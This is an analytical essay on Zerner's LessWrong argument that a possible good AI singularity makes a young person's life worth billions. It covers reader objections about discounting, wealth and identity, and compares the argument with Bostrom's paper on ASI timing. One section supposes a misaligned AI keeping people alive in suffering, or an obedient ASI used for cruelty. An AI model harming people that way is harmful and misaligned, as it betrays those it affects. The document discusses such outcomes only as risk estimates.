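He also doubted that arithmetic alone would make anyone feel that their life was worth $10 billion, so he finished with a thought experiment. He asked readers to imagine that they would live for 100,000 years unless something within their control killed them, with no illness, war or existential risk. He then asked whether they would get into a car at 8 a.m. and travel at 70 miles an hour with a driver who hadn't slept enough.

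The drowsy driver makes the risk worse than average, which slightly biases the question toward refusing the ride. Still, the question is useful because it separates what a person values from what they expect to happen. Someone who would get in anyway doesn't care much about distant years, so no survey of AI experts should change how they travel. Anyone who would refuse still has to account for the forecasts, which replace the guaranteed 100,000 years with a 24% chance of a long life that might last 100,000 years or 1,400.

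## What did readers object, and how well did Zerner answer?

Zerner's formula gives a year of life 90,000 years from now the same weight as the first year after the singularity. Most people apply some temporal discounting, which means they give a benefit less weight the further off it is. The reader who disputed accelerating returns under *How much should we value life?* thought the lack of discounting was a much more serious gap. The reader argued that there was little point in analysing the other inputs so closely when the length of life after the singularity could vary by ten orders of magnitude, and that anyone who put in 100 trillion years could justify almost any precaution.

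The reader guessed that Zerner really discounts exponentially, so that each year of delay cuts a benefit's value by the same percentage. The total value of even an endless life is then finite.

Zerner called the omission crucial and possibly the crux of the whole question. He agreed that people do discount, but he didn't see why they should. At 28, he saw no reason to give his 100-year-old self less weight. He felt less sure about a self 100,000 years away, but he thought it would be "just as conscious and real" and that he might come to regret having neglected it. At a trillion years, discounting began to seem intuitively sensible to him, though he admitted he couldn't say why it should start there and not earlier.

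### Can an argument make you care more about the distant future?

The critic doubted that "should" means anything here, because people want what they want, and suggested thinking of your future selves as other people. Hardly anyone is a perfect altruist, and a philosophy professor can't turn you into one by insisting on it. Similarly, you can't stop discounting just because you decide it's a mistake.

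Zerner replied with the example of an immature teenager who cares only about having fun now, and suggested that we wouldn't just say he values what he values. The critic would say that, and had studied hard as a teenager on the advice of adults and still thought that studying hard had been a bad decision. The critic also questioned why regret should let later values overrule earlier ones, since someone who regrets a pizza after dinner has learned nothing during the meal and has merely stopped being hungry. Zerner thought the later self would judge more accurately because it would take the earlier self's interests into account.

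The critic accepted that values shift, and that Zerner's probably had shifted after he thought hard about life after the singularity. But the critic thought this had increased the multiplier on the discounted total, and that Zerner was still discounting. Zerner agreed. He had already said that he should probably discount somewhat, though not too much.

Zerner also argued that anyone who finds death terrible must place a high value on the years it takes away. The critic dreaded death, but thought the dread was hard-coded by evolution and not based on reasoning. In the last reply of the exchange, Zerner said the dread's origin didn't matter, because a person who cared little about life beyond the age of 250 shouldn't find death so bad.

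Zerner's inference doesn't work, because people also dread death when they have only a few years left. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. Those patients didn't expect to live for thousands of years, so people can be strongly attached to life while caring a great deal about next year and very little about the year 50,000.

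### How much is "not too much"?

Zerner never named a discount rate. He asked the critic for one, and whether the years beyond about 500 were obviously negligible, but got no answer. His own revised inputs show how much depends on it. Take a 24% chance of reaching a good singularity, suppose that it comes in 40 years, and value each year afterwards at $500,000. If r is the yearly discount rate, then

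value = 0.24 × $500,000 × e^(−40r) / r

The term e^(−40r) accounts for the 40-year wait, and dividing by r adds up all the discounted years that follow. The formula assumes an endless life, which gives practically the same answer as 100,000 years at the rates below. With no discounting, the formula would give infinity, so the first row uses Zerner's 100,000 years.

| Yearly discount rate | Value of the years after the singularity | Indoor meal | One mile, careful driver |
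|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 billion | $480 | $30 |
| 0.01% | $1.2 billion | $48 | $3 |
| 0.1% | $115 million | $4.60 | $0.29 |
| 1% | $8 million | $0.32 | $0.02 |

At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, a 28-year-old gives the year he turns 100 about 93% of the weight of the present year, which is close to how Zerner said he felt. Yet even this low rate removes 99% of a life's value and brings the cost of dinner below $5. To keep a life worth $1 billion, enough to make eating out and driving hard choices, the rate can't be much above 0.01%. A year almost 6,000 years away would then still count for half as much as this one. So Zerner conceded more than he seems to have noticed when he accepted a little discounting.

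At a 1% discount rate, the singularity no longer dominates the calculation. Fifty ordinary years at $200,000 each are worth about $7.9 million, so the prospect of a good singularity only about doubles the value of a life.

The critic had said discounting would make the results more stable, and in one respect it does. At a 1% discount rate, the result is the same whether people live for 1,400 years or a trillion, and even immortality, which Zerner had refused to put into his formula, causes no problem. But the result now depends on the discount rate, which surveys of AI experts don't provide.

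Zerner could have given a good reply by returning to his first guess, that a year after a good singularity is worth a hundred ordinary years, or $20 million. The critic had allowed for this larger multiplier. It makes a life worth $4.6 billion at a 0.1% discount rate and about $320 million at 1%. Someone who expects life to become that good can discount the future and still have reason to worry about cars, but the argument then rests mostly on a guess about how pleasant the future will be.

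### Wealth

Another reader objected that how much people value their lives depends heavily on how much money they have. Someone might pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying. If their life expectancy then rose a hundredfold, under the formula they would pay $100,000 to avoid a 0.01% chance, which could bankrupt them. Zerner didn't see why wealth was relevant, since the payment was the same in both cases. He agreed that each dollar matters more as money runs out, but thought the enormous value of life after the singularity would outweigh this.

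The reader answered that there are far more ways to buy a 0.01% reduction in risk for $100,000. That seems right, and Zerner's reply doesn't address it. Someone who accepts the price once will keep getting the same offer, and a programmer's salary would cover it only a few times, so a programmer can't consistently act as if their life were worth $10 billion.

The objection is weaker against skipping a restaurant meal, because skipping one costs nothing. Zerner could have avoided it by measuring risks in time. His revised inputs give 24,000 expected years after the singularity, so a 4-in-100-million chance of death from an indoor meal means an expected loss of about eight hours of future life, and a carefully driven mile means a loss of about half an hour. You can weigh eight hours against an evening out without knowing your bank balance. Discounting still matters, because a rate of 0.1% a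 year reduces the loss from the meal to five minutes.

### Identity, copies and fates worse than death

One reader asked what it would mean for "you" to exist for 100,000 years, and whether it would be a problem if somebody replaced your mind today with that of your distant future self. Zerner said it would, because he would miss the years in between, but he felt sure that he would be the same person throughout. The reader then asked whether Zerner would relive his life from the start with everything he knows now. The reader argued that anyone who says yes is happy to overwrite a past self but would regard being overwritten by a future self as death. Zerner didn't see reliving his life as overwriting, because he would live 28 years, go back, and live them again, for a total of 56.

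That answer is consistent, since Zerner is counting years of experience in both cases, but it doesn't address the doubt behind the question. People change, and if a person loses 0.1% of what makes them who they are each year, only about 37% is left after a thousand years. Someone who cares about a future self in proportion to what is left will discount at 0.1% a year without making the teenager's mistake. Zerner felt "solid" about identity over time, but he gave no argument.

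Another comment, relying on a looser idea of identity, suggested that an aligned ASI could use everything a person had put on the internet to build a brain that behaved almost exactly like theirs, with some memories missing, so dying early might not matter much. The commenter distrusted the idea because it was a convenient excuse for not changing any habits. Zerner didn't reply, but his formula can treat reconstruction like cryonics, and even a 90% chance of success would leave $1.2 billion of the $12 billion. You would also have to accept the copy as yourself, and a copy made from forum posts seems a much worse candidate than a preserved brain.

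When a reader questioned whether people could always escape a bad singularity by choosing to die, Zerner admitted he was now less sure and said he planned to look into it before deciding on cryonics. His concern was sensible, because a frozen person can't decide at the last moment to stay dead. Another commenter thought the danger was small, because an AI would need goals aimed precisely at human misery to keep people alive and suffering, and creating such goals by accident should be about as hard as creating ones that lead to utopia.

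This is reassuring about accidents, but it doesn't cover people who deliberately use an obedient ASI to be cruel. How much that matters depends on how bad the result would be. If a year of the cruel outcome were a hundred times as bad as a year of the good one is good, and both lasted equally long, a 0.24% chance of the cruel outcome would cancel the expected benefit of Zerner's 24% chance of a good one.

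### Ageing, and when to build ASI

A reader who recommended David Sinclair's book *Lifespan* thought medicine might defeat ageing without ASI. The reader expected to live between 300 and 5,000 years if the treatments came in time. At $200,000 a year, that lifespan would be worth between $60 million and $1 billion, so part of Zerner's conclusion could hold even if ASI never arrived. The reader also argued that this makes AI safety more important, because people who already expect to live for centuries are more likely to be alive when ASI comes, have less reason to hurry, and have much more to lose if it is misaligned.

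Bostrom considers the same trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, looking at when people now alive should want ASI and leaving aside future generations. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. On his figures, the average person has about 40 years left without ASI and 1,400 with it, so launching it at once lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. But if we became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, since most of us would still be alive.

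Zerner and Bostrom both start from the huge number of years a person might gain, but draw very different practical lessons. Zerner wants to avoid a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of dying in a car, while Bostrom considers accepting a large risk of extinction. These positions are consistent because a car crash gains you nothing, whereas ASI might be the only way to get the extra years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) likewise concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles on AI than would be rational for humanity.

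Bostrom also discounts future years, which Zerner did not do. At 1.5% and 3%, the rates the paper calls low and medium, Zerner's years after the singularity are worth only $4.4 million and $1.2 million. Bostrom's argument holds up better because it compares one stretch of life with another, and discounting shrinks both, while Zerner's argument requires the distant years to be worth about a thousand times an ordinary life. At a 3% rate, the 97% threshold in Bostrom's simple comparison falls to about 44%, which is still a very high risk to accept.

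The paper also allows for diminishing returns, so an extra decade matters less to someone who already has 1,390 years than to someone who has 30. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The paper uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which ten times as many good years are worth only about 5.5 times as much. Applying this estimate to Zerner's figures lowers $12 billion to about $1.3 billion, if fifty ordinary years are still worth $10 million and there is no discounting. With Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespan, the figure falls to $56 million.

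Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### What became of the idea

Zerner had predicted that many readers would dismiss the post as wacky. He told his main critic that its reception was "decently strong evidence" that he had been right, though he allowed for other explanations. An obvious one is that readers noticed a missing input. The critic took the idea seriously enough to find the assumption it depended on.

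Ten later posts and comments on LessWrong, dated October 2021 to July 2022, link to Zerner's post. One of the comments appeared under *Covid 1/6/22* (2022), a pandemic update. The update took the ordinary view that Zerner had argued against, that young people are very unlikely to die and shouldn't make minimising that risk a major task in life.

The question *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, from July 2022, also links to the post. Most respondents took short timelines as a reason to enjoy the present or to work on AI safety. Several were saving less for retirement, one had asked out their crushes, and another was moving from particle physics to alignment. Only one described anything like Zerner's caution. They had once worried about Covid and cars because they put a very high value on life, but they now valued it less and had given up the caution. They were also leaning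 against wearing a mouth guard for their tooth-grinding because the damage was far in the future.

They didn't explain why the value had fallen. In Zerner's formula, a person is more likely to live to see ASI if it arrives sooner, so shorter timelines alone should make them more careful. Much worse odds of a good outcome could explain the fall, but a discount rate of about 0.01% could also explain it without any change in beliefs about AI.
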